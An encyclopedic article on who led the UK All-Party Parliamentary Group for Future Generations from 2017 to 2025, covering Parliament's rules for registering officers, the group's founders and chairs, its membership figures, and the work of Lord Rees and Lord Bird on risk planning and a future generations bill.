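# Who has led the UK All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations

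## How Parliament records a group's leaders, and the first officers (2017 to 2018)

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations is an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers in the UK Parliament. Its members want to counter short-term thinking in British politics and draw attention to catastrophic risks, including existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The group dates from October 2017. Its first chair was Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge. Bambos Charalambous, another Labour MP, followed him as chair, with Lord Bird as co-chair. Bird is a crossbench peer, a member of the House of Lords who belongs to no party group. The group dropped off Parliament's register in March 2024 and returned with new officers in November 2025.

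Parliament's rules attach duties to one of the titles in that list and leave the rest almost undefined, so this section explains the rules before naming the officers.

### What the register contains

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) has no official standing. Under the rules in force when this group began, the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015), an APPG consisted of members of both Houses who joined together to pursue a topic or interest. It had to be open to every MP and peer, and it had to avoid presenting itself in a way that could lead people to confuse it with a select committee, an official body that scrutinises government. Two of this group's later staff, Brian and Hilton (2021), explained in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* that APPGs have no formal powers or funding, so charities or companies pay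 for many of the more active ones.

A registered group may use the word "parliamentary" and a version of the crowned portcullis emblem, book rooms on the parliamentary estate, and advertise its meetings in the whips' weekly notices. Hundreds of groups have registered. UK Parliament's *Register Of All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2018), in the edition of 18 July, lists "Future Generations" along with groups on subjects as varied as pigeon racing, jazz and artificial intelligence.

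The Commons treats UK Parliament's *Register of All-Party Parliamentary Groups* as the authoritative list and reissues it about every six weeks. Each entry gives the group's title, a statement of purpose in no more than 50 words, and a category (country group, subject group or club). It names the MPs and peers elected as the group's officers, with the post and party of each. It also gives contact details for the chair and, if the group has them, a public enquiry point and a website. The entry must name any outside organisation that acts as the group's secretariat (the staff or volunteers who organise its meetings and paperwork) if those services are worth enough to register. Finally, it lists benefits, in money or in kind, from any source outside Parliament that gave more than £1,500 in a calendar year.

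Register entries from this period could be brief. In UK Parliament's *Register Of All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2019), the entry for the group on game and wildlife conservation has a one-sentence purpose and four officers. It lists Sir Nicholas Soames, a Conservative MP, as "Chair & Registered Contact", Angela Smith as deputy chair, and two peers simply as "Officer".

The register does not list a group's members. Instead, the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards required each APPG to publish its membership list on its website or supply it on request. The Commissioner defined an active member as someone who had asked to be on the group's mailing list, so membership takes little commitment. Any membership figure comes from the group and its staff. Officers, however, are elected at a general meeting, and the group has to report the result to Parliament.

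Student and volunteer work may not appear in an entry either, because groups did not have to register the services of volunteers who gave their own time. This group's secretariat consisted of students and volunteers for its first year and a half, so a reader who had only the register might never learn who was organising it.

### The rules on officers

The House of Commons first made rules for registering such groups in December 1985 and agreed the version that applied in 2017 on 13 May 2014, according to a Standards Committee report published by UK Parliament. The requirements for officers were short:

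- a group needed at least four officers, all of them MPs or peers;
- at least two had to be MPs, and one of these had to be the chair, who was also the registered contact;
- at least one officer had to come from a governing party and at least one from the main opposition party;
- peers could hold any post, including co-chair, except that of chair and registered contact.

The same conditions appear in the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Registration Form for All-Party Parliamentary Groups*, issued in June 2017 for the new Parliament. They still applied in spring 2021, when the APPG for Climate Change filled in *Registering the Result of an Annual General Meeting (AGM)* (2021). Parliament reformed the rules only in 2023 and 2024.

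"Chair & Registered Contact" was the only mandatory post, and each group could have only one. The holder signed a declaration promising to ensure that the group followed the rules of the House, and had to make sure that any secretariat knew and followed them too. If someone complained about a group, the Commissioner would normally seek evidence from the chair first. The other titles carried no such duties, and the form mentioned co-chair, vice-chair, secretary and treasurer only as titles that groups commonly used.

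A peer who became co-chair could be as active as any MP in running meetings and leading campaigns, but the MP serving alongside the peer was the one who answered to Parliament. This was the arrangement between Lord Bird, a peer, and Charalambous, an MP.

The rules set a minimum number of officers but no maximum, and some groups appointed many. In March 2021, the climate change group reported one chair and eleven vice-chairs, including Zeichner. Being one of so many vice-chairs is poor evidence that someone did much in the group.

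A group had to announce an election in the whips' notices, normally a week ahead. At least five parliamentarians, including an MP, had to attend, and only parliamentarians could vote. The group then had 28 days to register the result. A new edition of the register came out about every six weeks, so a change of chair should appear there within about ten weeks.

### From a student project to a parliamentary group

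The idea for the group came from three students, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan. They belonged to the Cambridge Future of Sentience Society, a student society that the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had helped to set up in 2016. The students compared how different countries give future generations some voice in government. *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2018) presented their findings, and its first recommendation was to form an APPG.

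*Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* was published on 1 February 2018, when the group already existed. The *our research* section of the group's website credits the paper with leading to the group's creation, which is true of the research but not of the published paper. In a note to the version reprinted in an anthology, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) confirmed that the group was registered in October 2017 and that they had taken part in creating it.

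They chose such a weak body because of what had happened to stronger ones. Israel's commission for future generations, which could veto legislation, lasted from 2001 to 2006. Hungary's commissioner, who could take polluters to court, began work in 2008 and lost most of the office's powers within four years. Finland's Committee for the Future, made up of 17 members of parliament with little formal power, had been running since 1993. Jones and her co-authors concluded that politicians tend to reject institutions that receive too much power too early. They admitted that a body politicians will tolerate may be too weak to protect anyone.

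Few kinds of body would be easier to accept than an APPG. The students thought one could build cross-party support, give charities and campaigners a way in, and perhaps eventually lead to a formal committee of both Houses. They estimated it would take "a mere 10 interested Parliamentarians", though the official rules required only five people in the room and four willing to be officers. They also proposed that CSER or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute might support the group, much as a research centre at Turku University worked with the Finnish committee. CSER took on the role.

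CSER gave two accounts of who founded the group. In its report on the inaugural meeting, it wrote that it had "supported the formation" of the group, which it believed to be the first body of its kind founded by parliamentarians rather than by governments or civil society. Three months later it described the group as "created by Cambridge students". Both accounts are accurate if they refer to different acts. Students had the idea, did the research and approached the politicians, but only MPs and peers could elect officers and put the group on the register.

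### The first officers

The inaugural meeting elected the following officers, according to CSER. The parties are added here.

| Officer | Post | House and affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Zeichner | Chair | Commons, Labour |
| Bambos Charalambous | Vice-chair | Commons, Labour |
| Cheryl Gillan | Officer | Commons, Conservative |
| Lord Rees | Officer | Lords, crossbench |

The rules required at least four officers. Gillan, a former Secretary of State for Wales, was the only one of the four from the governing party, so the group could not have registered without her or another Conservative. Charalambous had entered Parliament only that June. CSER had a stake in the event it was reporting on, but it had a speaker and several staff in the room, and enthusiasm is unlikely to have distorted a list of names.

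Martin Rees was the best-known of them. He was a cosmologist who had co-founded CSER and was then Astronomer Royal, an honorary title in the royal household. He had also written for general readers about threats to humanity, above all in *Our Final Century* (2003), which gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century. As a peer he could not have been the registered chair, and his title, "officer", was the lowest available. But he connected the group with CSER, which housed its secretariat, and he gave the main speech on the day the group began.

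Rees told the meeting that most children born now will still be alive in the twenty-second century, and that neither their interests nor those of the other people alive then should be ignored. He complained that political decisions are growing more short-term even as our knowledge and horizons widen, to the point where medieval governments seem to have planned better for the distant future. He added that many earlier generations were optimistic about the future, whereas we have increasing reason to be pessimistic about the prospects we are creating. The medieval comparison is more a provocation than a finding, and CSER's summary gives no evidence for it. The point about lifespans is clearly useful in Parliament because it shows that "future generations" include children MPs have already met.

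Simon Beard, a researcher at CSER, also spoke. He discussed how hard it is to regulate technologies such as AI whose full potential may not be known for years but whose development people can still influence.

The group launched publicly in Parliament on 22 January 2018. CSER reported that seventeen other MPs and peers from across the political spectrum had joined Zeichner, including Rees. If the other two officers were also among them, the group had fourteen supporters without a post. The count comes from CSER, not the register, and doesn't show how active any of the eighteen were. Rees called future generations "the ultimate unrepresented constituency" and said it was shameful that most decisions are so short-term, given how much the living owe to their forebears.

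CSER's announcement of the launch quoted Rees and Natalie Jones, but not Zeichner. By then Jones was coordinating the secretariat with a fellow volunteer, Tildy Stokes. In a newspaper article that CSER republished in part, the students wrote that they had "mobilized" academics, industry leaders, MPs and peers to form the group, and that it would focus on extreme technological risks.

The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD), which worked on the links between democratic government and sustainability, described the group's aims in *New APPG for Cross-Party Dialogue on Future Generations* (2017). The group aimed to give the parties a place to discuss short-termism and to find ways of bringing longer-term considerations into present decisions, on subjects from climate change and public health to existential risks from new technology. FDSD's *All parties for tomorrow* (2018)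 reported that by April 2018 the secretariat was planning a year of speaker events, roundtables and briefings on catastrophic risks. The secretariat had also informally supported FDSD's proposal for a House of Lords committee on future generations. These were the group's intentions under Zeichner, but it is hard to tell how much was Zeichner's doing, because the published accounts attribute the plans to the secretariat or to the group as a whole.

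### The first change of chair

Charalambous replaced Zeichner sometime after 6 April 2018, when FDSD still named Zeichner as chair. The July 2018 list of groups confirms that the group was registered, and so had an MP as chair, but it gives only the groups' titles, not their officers.

Lord Bird, the founder of the *Big Issue*, a magazine sold by homeless people, was the group's co-chair by 21 June 2019, according to a UK Parliament news item of that date, *Lords debates policymaking and future generations* (2019). He proposed a Lords debate on future generations that month. The week after the news item, he pressed ministers on what they required of public bodies, in an exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Future Generations Debate* (2019). His question followed up a written answer from November 2018, but an interest in the subject at that date would not prove that he held a post.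 The evidence for Charalambous dates from March 2020, when the author note to his article *We must look to the long-term* described him as chair.

The rules suggest a narrower range. A group's reporting year normally began on the day of its inaugural meeting, and the annual general meeting, where members elected officers, had to take place in the four months after that year ended. The group first met in October 2017, so its first such election was due between October 2018 and February 2019. If both men took up their posts then, they were in place by March 2019, when, according to Brian and Hilton, a full-time secretariat took over from the students and volunteers. The handover therefore probably happened between April 2018 and March 2019, most likely in the winter of 2018 to 2019. An extraordinary general meeting could have brought the change forward, and the two men may have taken office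 on different days.

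## Bambos Charalambous as chair and Lord Bird as co-chair: officers and membership (2019 to early 2024)

Charalambous was probably chair, and Bird co-chair, by March 2019, when a paid secretariat took over from the students. A 2020 impact report by staff of the APPG for Future Generations gives them these titles in its account of that month. The staff were writing more than a year later and may have used the titles both men held by then, but UK Parliament was calling Bird co-chair by June 2019, which supports the March date.

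Charalambous was the Labour MP for Enfield Southgate, in north London, and had been vice-chair since the group's first meeting. By 2021 he sat on Labour's front bench. The group's web page *Our research* describes him as a "frontbench Minister", but Labour was in opposition and had no ministers. He was still chair in March 2023, when the group published a report on rebuilding Ukraine with him as one of its patrons.

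Bird, the founder of *The Big Issue*, is a crossbench peer, and UK Parliament's *Lord Bird* lists him as a current member of the House of Lords. Charalambous kept his seat in the Commons at the general election of December 2019, which Bird, as a peer, did not have to contest.

### Why people take Bird for the chair

People often take Lord Bird for the group's chair, partly because he used the title "co-chair" in public. He did so, for instance, in the author note to *The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill will enshrine longterm planning*, a PoliticsHome article he wrote with the Conservative MP Simon Fell. The title usually implies equal rank, but the top post in the register was reserved for an MP.

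Publicity also linked the group with Bird, who had the backing of The Big Issue, the magazine he founded, and a bill with his name attached. He presented the bill to MPs and peers at a House of Lords reception in February 2020, and the group endorsed it at the end of the meeting. The Big Issue's *Lord John Bird's Future Generations Bill is "the start of a movement"* describes the room as packed and the response as "rapturous", though the magazine was covering its own founder and may have exaggerated the enthusiasm. Anyone who knew the group only from that article could easily have thought that Bird ran it.

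CSER reposted the story, Geraghty (2020), *Future Generations Bill is "the start of a movement"*, with a photograph from the group's annual general meeting. The caption names Charalambous, the Green MP Caroline Lucas and Bird, but does not give their roles.

Charalambous had a quieter project, the group's inquiry into long-term thinking in policy. He announced the following month that he would chair it himself. The APPG secretariat's *Future Generations Strategy 2020-21* (2020) reflects the same division, with the inquiry under Charalambous and the campaign for the bill under Bird.

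In that strategy the staff also listed a change of chair or co-chair as a threat, along with the economic effects of Covid on fundraising and the risk of a publicity blunder. The group would have had to find a replacement only if it lost Charalambous.

### The elections of 2020, 2021 and 2022

The group held annual general meetings in February 2020, in February 2021 and on 8 June 2022. The 2020 meeting came two months after a general election and probably also re-established the group, because groups have to register again in each new Parliament. That would explain why the group's accounting year later ran from 12 February to 11 February instead of starting in October, when the group was founded.

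The 2021 meeting took place online, together with the launch of a paper on how the UK manages risk. Brian and Hilton counted nine MPs and fourteen peers at the launch, though some may have come for the paper and taken no part in the election.

Far fewer people came in 2022. The APPG's minutes, *Annual General Meeting* (2022), list six parliamentarians: Charalambous and the Liberal Democrat Wera Hobhouse from the Commons, and Lord Rees, Lord Browne, Lord Selkirk and Baroness Uddin from the Lords. The rules required five. Those present re-elected all the current officers together, including those absent, on the grounds that everyone had already had a chance to say whether they wanted to continue. They also elected Baroness Uddin as a vice-chair.

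The minutes do not list Bird as present or name the re-elected officers. We can infer fairly safely that he remained co-chair, because the staff had thanked him as co-chair in October 2021 and the meeting re-elected all the existing officers.

The group also held the meeting only three days before its deadline, which fell on about 11 June, four months after the group's year ended on 11 February. In their 2020 strategy, the staff had named an "administrative misstep" as something that could lead the group to lose its status.

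### The other officers

Wikipedia has carried two different lists of the group's officers. The earlier one, copied from the group's register entry of 24 February 2020, has nine names (seven MPs and two peers). The later one has thirteen (six MPs and seven peers). The table compares both lists with what the group and its staff published. "Officer" means anyone the group elected, and in some rows it may refer to a vice-chair.

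| Name | House and party | Post | Entry of 24 February 2020 (Wikipedia copy) | Later Wikipedia list | Other dated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bambos Charalambous | Commons, Labour | Chair | Yes | Yes | Chair in March 2019, October 2021, June 2022 and March 2023 |
| Lord Bird | Lords, crossbench | Co-chair | Yes | Yes | Co-chair in March 2019, June 2019 and October 2021 |
| Lord Rees | Lords, crossbench | Officer | Yes | Yes | Officer from October 2017 |
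| Cheryl Gillan | Commons, Conservative | Officer | Yes | No | Officer from October 2017; died April 2021 |
| Daniel Zeichner | Commons, Labour | Officer | Yes | Yes | Chair from October 2017 until at least April 2018 |
| Anna McMorrin | Commons, Labour | Officer | Yes | Yes | |
| Liz Saville Roberts | Commons, Plaid Cymru | Officer | Yes | Yes | |
| Caroline Lucas | Commons, Green | Officer | Yes | Yes | At the February 2020 meeting |
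| Simon Fell | Commons, Conservative | Vice-chair | Yes | Yes | Vice-chair in October 2021 |
| Lord Balfe | Lords, Conservative | Officer | No | Yes | |
| Lord Harris | Lords, probably Labour | Officer | No | Yes | |
| Lord Hastings | Lords, crossbench | Officer | No | Yes | |
| Baroness Watkins | Lords, crossbench | Officer | No | Yes | |
| Baroness Prashar | Lords, crossbench | Officer | No | Yes | |
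| Philippa Whitford | Commons, SNP | Vice-chair | No | No | Vice-chair in October 2021 |
| Wera Hobhouse | Commons, Liberal Democrat | Vice-chair | No | No | Vice-chair in October 2021 |
| Baroness Uddin | Lords, non-affiliated | Vice-chair | No | No | Elected 8 June 2022 |

The February 2020 list is believable, even at second hand, because it dates from the same month as the annual general meeting and includes all four officers from 2017. Zeichner had stayed on after giving up the chair. The five newcomers were Bird and four MPs, who added Plaid Cymru and the Greens to the parties represented. One of the MPs was Fell, a Conservative first elected two months earlier, so the group no longer depended on Gillan alone for its officer from the governing party.

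Rees, the CSER co-founder, is on both lists. In 2020 the APPG for Future Generations also described him as its "sponsoring peer" and counted his support as a gift in kind, but "sponsoring peer" was the staff's own description, not a usual officer title.

The list of thirteen is much less reliable. Wikipedia still cites the February 2020 register for it, which cannot be right if that edition listed nine names, including Gillan's. Most likely an editor changed the names without updating the reference. Gillan's absence suggests the list dates from after her death in April 2021, though she could have stepped down earlier.

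It is also unclear which Lord Harris this was, since both Labour and the Conservatives had a peer of that name. It is more likely to have been Labour's Lord Harris of Haringey, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, one of the bodies that took an interest in the group's risk paper.

The bigger problem is that the list of thirteen omits Whitford and Hobhouse, both of whom Brian and Hilton called vice-chairs in October 2021. The 2020 impact report mentioned Hobhouse without a title, as someone the staff had just started working with, so she probably became a vice-chair after the middle of that year, most likely at the February 2021 meeting. If so, a list from after April 2021 should include her.

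Perhaps the list is older than it looks, the editor missed two names, or the staff used "vice-chair" for people the group had not yet elected. The last explanation seems the least likely, because Brian and Hilton worked closely with both MPs and had to handle the group's paperwork. Their account is more reliable than an unsourced list, but it can't establish what the register contained.

UK Parliament's *Registers published in 2021* (2021) lists nine editions, dated from 27 January to 29 December. Any officers elected at the February meeting should first appear in the 10 March or 21 April edition. Checking those two editions should resolve the conflict between the Wikipedia list and the staff's account.

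The claim that most of the officers were peers is unreliable because it depends on whether Whitford and Hobhouse are counted. The list of thirteen omits them and has seven peers and six MPs, which could suggest that the group's leadership had shifted towards the Lords. Including them gives eight MPs and seven peers. Baroness Uddin's election in 2022 would then have made the numbers equal, provided nobody had left in the meantime.

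### How many members the group had

The secretariat supplied all the totals.

| Date | Members |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2019 | 23 |
| 5 April 2020 | 75 |
| 1 June 2020 | 80 |
| January 2021 | about 100 |
| June 2021 | 108 |

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, also puts the membership at more than 100 in *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a page for donors. The figure probably came from the group itself, so it adds little as confirmation.

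The list grew from 23 members in March 2019 to 75 in April 2020, even though the group lost a number of members at the December 2019 election. The staff did not say how many, but MPs who retire or lose their seats have to come off the list, so the group must have recruited more than 52 people. The staff believed that without paid help the group would have shrunk and probably would not have survived the election. They were judging the value of their own jobs, but their fear was reasonable for a group that began with only 23 members.

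Growth then slowed. The group gained 28 members in the thirteen months from June 2020, about half as many as in the thirteen months to April 2020. Its costs rose from about £38,000 over fifteen months to £63,500 over thirteen. Most of the spending in both periods was not on recruitment, which staff estimated took about 5% of their time. They usually invited parliamentarians who had come to an event or taken part in a relevant debate, and they may have reached the most willing people first.

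### Party balance and targets

Brian and Hilton broke the membership down by party at the end of June 2021.

| Party or group | Members |
|---|---|
| Labour | 38 |
| Conservative | 29 |
| Crossbench | 19 |
| SNP | 6 |
| Liberal Democrat | 6 |
| Green | 3 |
| DUP | 2 |
| Non-affiliated | 2 |
| Plaid Cymru | 1 |
| Bishop | 1 |
| **Sum** | **107** |

The sum is one short of the stated total of 108. The missing member may be a Conservative, because Brian and Hilton gave the Conservative share as 28%, which matches 30 members out of 108, whereas 29 out of 107 is 27%. But the percentage may come from a slightly different date, so this is only a guess.

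The members came from a wide range of parties for a group whose first officers came from two parties and included one crossbencher. All three Greens then in Parliament, one MP and two peers, must have been on the membership list. Labour was still clearly the largest party, with just over a third of the members.

In the 2020 impact report, the staff described the membership as spread fairly evenly between the Houses and across the parties. But in the strategy they wrote that summer, they listed as weaknesses that the group had fewer MPs than peers and more Labour members than Conservatives. Labour members still outnumbered Conservatives in 2021. It is harder to say whether peers still outnumbered MPs, because the breakdown does not divide the main parties by House.

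The strategy set two targets for the membership, both for the summer recess of 2021:

- **Size.** The staff wanted 10% of all MPs and peers on the list. They went from 5.5% to 7.5%. Reaching 10% would have taken about 144 members, 36 more than they had.
- **Conservative share.** They wanted at least a quarter of the members to be Conservatives, and had 28%.

The Conservative target was the easier one to meet. The party had won 365 of the 650 Commons seats in 2019 and held about a third of the Lords, so it made up roughly two-fifths of Parliament. At 28% Conservative, the group had met its goal but still under-represented the governing party, whose support it needed to get anything through the Commons.

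The staff told their funders that membership had missed its target and had not grown as much as expected. This makes their totals easier to trust, since they had every reason to make the membership look healthy.

### What a name on the list meant

People could join just by asking to be on the mailing list. Brian and Hilton used a stricter test and regarded seven MPs as "highly engaged". Elsewhere in their report, they added at least four peers who were willing to champion the cause. That makes about eleven people out of 108, or one in ten.

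Attendance was a little better. The median event drew 13 parliamentarians, against a target of ten a month. MPs made up 40% of those who came, so a typical event had about five MPs and eight peers. Even if all of them were members, about seven in eight members were absent. The staff had also hoped to find five members who would put questions to ministers for the group. They found seven MPs who were keen enough, but rarely asked them to do it.

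The staff did not name the seven engaged MPs, so they cannot be assumed to be the seven MPs who were officers in February 2020. One of those officers, Gillan, had died by the time the staff were counting. Officers were not necessarily active either. If the list of thirteen is accurate, only two of the people on it, Charalambous and Rees, came to the June 2022 meeting at which the group re-elected its officers.

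## What the officers did with their posts, and who set the agenda (2019 to 2023)

Attendance at the group's meetings is a poor guide to what its officers did elsewhere in Parliament. Lord Bird, for instance, introduced his bill on future generations for the fourth time a month after the June 2022 annual general meeting. The initiative that got furthest came from Lord Rees, whose only title in the group was "officer".

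### Lord Rees and the risk committee

The House of Lords appoints a few temporary committees each year to study a subject for about twelve months, and peers submit competing proposals for the subjects. In 2020 Rees proposed an inquiry into how the government assesses and plans for risks. According to *APPG on Future Generations impact report* (weeatquince, 2020), the group worked with Rees on the proposal, and 16 of its other members supported it. Weeatquince is the username of Sam Hilton, who then ran the secretariat.

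Rees presented the case himself on 13 July to the Lords Liaison Committee, which chooses between the proposals. According to the transcript, *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (House of Lords Liaison Committee, 2020), he began with the national risk register, which had expected a new virus to cause up to 100 deaths. He argued that the government was neglecting other disasters that had not yet happened on that scale, such as a widespread failure of the electricity grid, bioterrorism or a massive release of radiation. He said that multiplying the probability of such events by their consequences, as insurers do to set premiums, would justify spending billions or tens of billions, and that actual spending was "peanuts in comparison".

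Rees gave no probabilities, so his calculation was rough. But four months into a pandemic, peers hardly needed persuading that the register could be badly wrong. Their main worry was duplication. Earl Howe asked Rees to keep the inquiry off Covid-19, which other committees were already covering, and Rees agreed. He also said that 21 peers had expressed interest. This is consistent with Hilton's figure, since a peer could back the inquiry without belonging to the group.

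The Liaison Committee had 24 proposals to choose from. On 29 July 2020 the Lords agreed to two of them, Rees's and one on sport and recreation (Hansard, 2020). *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025) dates this success to April 2020, three months too early. In April the committee was recommending a pause in special inquiries because of the pandemic (Hansard, 2021).

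The Lords appointed the new Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee on 15 October 2020, with Lord Arbuthnot as chair and Rees as one of its twelve members. It heard 85 witnesses, received 99 written submissions and read a restricted version of the government's own risk assessment. In its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published on 3 December 2021, the committee found that the government's process was too secretive, was biased against unlikely but very damaging events, and failed to account for how one disaster can set off another. It wanted the government to put less effort into forecasting particular disasters and more into general resilience, with annual independent audits.

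The committee could not press for any of this because it ceased to exist on the day it published its report (UK Parliament, *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee*). The Cabinet Office published its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) on 17 March 2022. Ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the report, which committed them to very little. The Lords did not debate the report until 12 January 2023, more than a year after the report's publication (Hansard, 2023).

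Some changes followed. Hilton found in December 2025 that the government now assessed some risks over five years instead of two and relied less on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each. There was also a new Head of Resilience, though without statutory powers. The rules on public spending had not changed, and the public register still left out some very unlikely catastrophes, such as a supervolcano eruption.

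### Lord Bird's bill

Bird admitted that he had "nicked" his Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill from Wales, which passed a similar law in 2015. According to Bird (2022), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes*, the bill would require public bodies to pursue national wellbeing goals and publish assessments of how their decisions affect future generations. The government would have to report on risks and trends over at least the next 25 years and set out plans for dealing with them. A new commission could investigate public bodies and take them to court.

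It was a private member's bill, introduced by an individual member instead of the government, and such bills rarely become law. Bird's first version, dated 21 October 2019 (UK Parliament, 2019), fell when Parliament dissolved for the December election. Peers debated the general principles of the second version at its second reading on 13 March 2020 (UK Parliament, *Lords debates Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, 2020). Hilton counted 20 peers who spoke in favour, but the government said it could not support the bill as it stood.

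The third version of the bill went furthest. Hansard's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021) records that at the second reading on 25 June 2021, Bird described meeting a new MP who asked what the bill would do for a constituent in desperate trouble. He said he had told her "Nothing", then asked what would have happened if her predecessors had dealt with the problem when it began.

Thirty-six peers spoke, and the secretariat counted only three who opposed the bill. One of the three, Lord Moylan, called it anti-democratic because it rested on the idea that voters cannot be trusted with the future. Lord True, for the government, said ministers shared Bird's aims but not his methods. He argued that a powerful commission whose members served for seven years might entrench one view of the future, when Parliament exists to argue about such views, and that departments might leave long-term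 thinking to the commission.

Lord True also doubted that the courts could enforce the bill's duties. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, who had chaired a commission on justice in Wales, liked the bill because he thought they could. He thought the duties in the Welsh law might be too vague to enforce, and that without enforceable duties governments would always put the electoral cycle first. The two disagreed about how far elected governments should be able to bind their successors, and the debate did not settle the question.

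No peer proposed an amendment, so the bill skipped its committee stage. The Lords passed it on 4 February 2022, when Bird said he hoped it would not "get kicked into the long grass", according to Hansard's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022). It reached the Commons four days later. Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2021-22* (2021) lists a second reading there for 6 May 2022, but the bill fell when the session ended. Bird introduced it again on 8 July 2022. Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2022-23* (2022) shows that this version got no further than its first reading, a formality without debate.

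Neither peer said much about AI when making the case for his project. Rees did not include it among the threats he listed to the House of Lords Liaison Committee, though his committee later took evidence on AI as one of its case studies. Bird's June 2021 speeches in Hansard were about poverty, homelessness and mental health. He came closest to discussing technology when he worried about children's "digital separation from each other". Both men may well have spoken about AI on other occasions.

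### Fell, Whitford, Hobhouse and Charalambous

Simon Fell, the Conservative vice-chair, introduced his own version of Bird's bill in the Commons on 21 June 2021, four days before the Lords debate. Caroline Lucas had introduced an earlier one, which appears in UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations (No. 2) Bill* (2020), but a Conservative sponsor was more useful when the Conservatives had a large majority. In *Why I’m Introducing a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, Fell claimed endorsements from eight political parties and more than 100 organisations. Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations (No. 2) Bill 2021-22* (2021) lists its second reading for 10 December 2021, but despite the endorsements this bill also fell when the session ended. Fell was also the Commons sponsor of Bird's bill, as UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022) shows.

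Philippa Whitford, an SNP vice-chair, worked through her party. Brian and Hilton wrote that she became interested after one of the group's events and wanted a similar law for Scotland. The secretariat introduced her to the Welsh future generations commissioner and helped draft a resolution, which the SNP conference passed by a large majority in November 2020. The party's next manifesto promised a law requiring Scottish public bodies to consider the long-term consequences of their decisions, though under the title "Wellbeing and Sustainable Development".

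The promise has not produced a commissioner. The Scottish Government held a consultation in 2023, and opinion was mixed on whether a commissioner was needed. By December 2025 Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, had introduced her own bill, which Hilton thought unlikely to pass before the 2026 election.

Wera Hobhouse, the Liberal Democrat vice-chair, applied for a Commons debate on global human security, and the committee that allocates time to backbenchers chose her subject. The debate was meant to widen "national security" to include global and future threats. Brian and Hilton had hoped for a debate on the findings of the group's own inquiry and regarded this one as a partial substitute. Hobhouse also spoke up for a future generations bill in the Queen's Speech debate in May 2021 and called for a national risk assessment covering the next 25 years. Neither this speech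 nor the one on global human security changed the law.

Bambos Charalambous chaired that inquiry, whose witnesses included former heads of the civil service and the Nobel laureate Angus Deaton. Caroline Baylon, of the secretariat, took the lead in choosing speakers and drafting the report. The group never published it. Hilton described a near-final draft that was by then out of date but that Baylon still hoped to rewrite.

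### How far the officers led

The secretariat wrote some of what officers said or published under their names. Brian and Hilton reported that staff drafted speaking notes and an article for Hobhouse's debate, and "some words" for her speech in May 2021. Staff also wrote a joint article for Bird and Fell that encouraged MPs to sign up for Wellbeing Week, a series of online meetings with young campaigners in January 2021. This is probably the article that appeared on PoliticsHome.

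The choice of subjects is a better test of who led the group than who wrote the words, because politicians routinely use other people's drafts and still answer for what they say. Hilton acknowledged that from March 2019 the group's work followed members' interests but also "aligned with my interest areas", which were long-term decision-making, national risk management and preparing for pandemics. Baylon took over most of the work in 2022. Her background was in defence and foresight (the systematic study of possible futures), and the group moved towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning.

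The officers had barely changed, so new leadership cannot explain the new subjects. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 may explain them, since many parliamentarians would have wanted to discuss Ukraine that year whoever ran the secretariat. But Hilton, who knew both the staff and the members, linked the change to Baylon and wondered whether some funders had paid for work that did not match their interests. These funders were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.

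Charalambous put his name to the group's Ukraine paper, but Baylon was one of its two lead authors, according to the APPG for Future Generations. Baylon also did much of the work on the inquiry, although the chair formally led it. Charalambous may have directed both projects in private, but the published accounts contain little sign of it.

Bird depended on the group far less. Brian and Hilton wrote that he and his team at The Big Issue had primarily led the campaign for the bill, and FDSD's *Wellbeing of future generations* also calls him the campaign's leader. The campaign had its own manager, whom the secretariat met at least weekly. In March 2020 Bird's office organised two open letters without the group's help, one from 12 MPs in the *Guardian* and one from 38 peers in the *Financial Times*. The secretariat still spent about a quarter of its time on the campaign and helped redesign the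 bill to appeal to Conservatives.

In October 2021 Brian and Hilton suggested that the group might focus less on the bill in its current form. Bird reintroduced it the following July with the same long title, which states a bill's purpose, so he was evidently not taking direction from the secretariat. His own staff may have influenced him more. When the bill passed the Lords, he called the group "sterling" but said his office had "led me on this" and had "pushed me, cajoled me and supported me", according to Hansard.

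Rees had been writing about catastrophic risks long before the group existed, and could have proposed the inquiry without it. The secretariat gave him research and organised support. Hilton said staff had "requested" the committee and spoke of "our request", whereas Hansard lists only Rees as the proposer. Both descriptions can be true, but only a peer could make the proposal, and Rees had to answer the Liaison Committee's questions.

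### The secretariat's estimates of its own impact

Hilton tried to estimate how much the group had contributed to two outcomes, the Scottish plan and the government's promise, in its March 2021 review of foreign and security policy, to "review our approach to risk assessment". Hilton and Baylon had written a paper urging better risk management, and the Deputy National Security Adviser wrote to thank Hilton for contributing to the government's review. In 2025 Hilton revised the figures and assessed the risk review and the Lords committee together.

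| Outcome | Year of estimate | Impact | Attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk review | 2021 | High | 85% | 67% |
| Risk review and Lords committee together | 2025 | Medium (uncertain) | 50% | 67% |
| Scottish plans | 2021 | Medium | 95% | 95% |
| Scottish plans | 2025 | Low | 45% | 95% |

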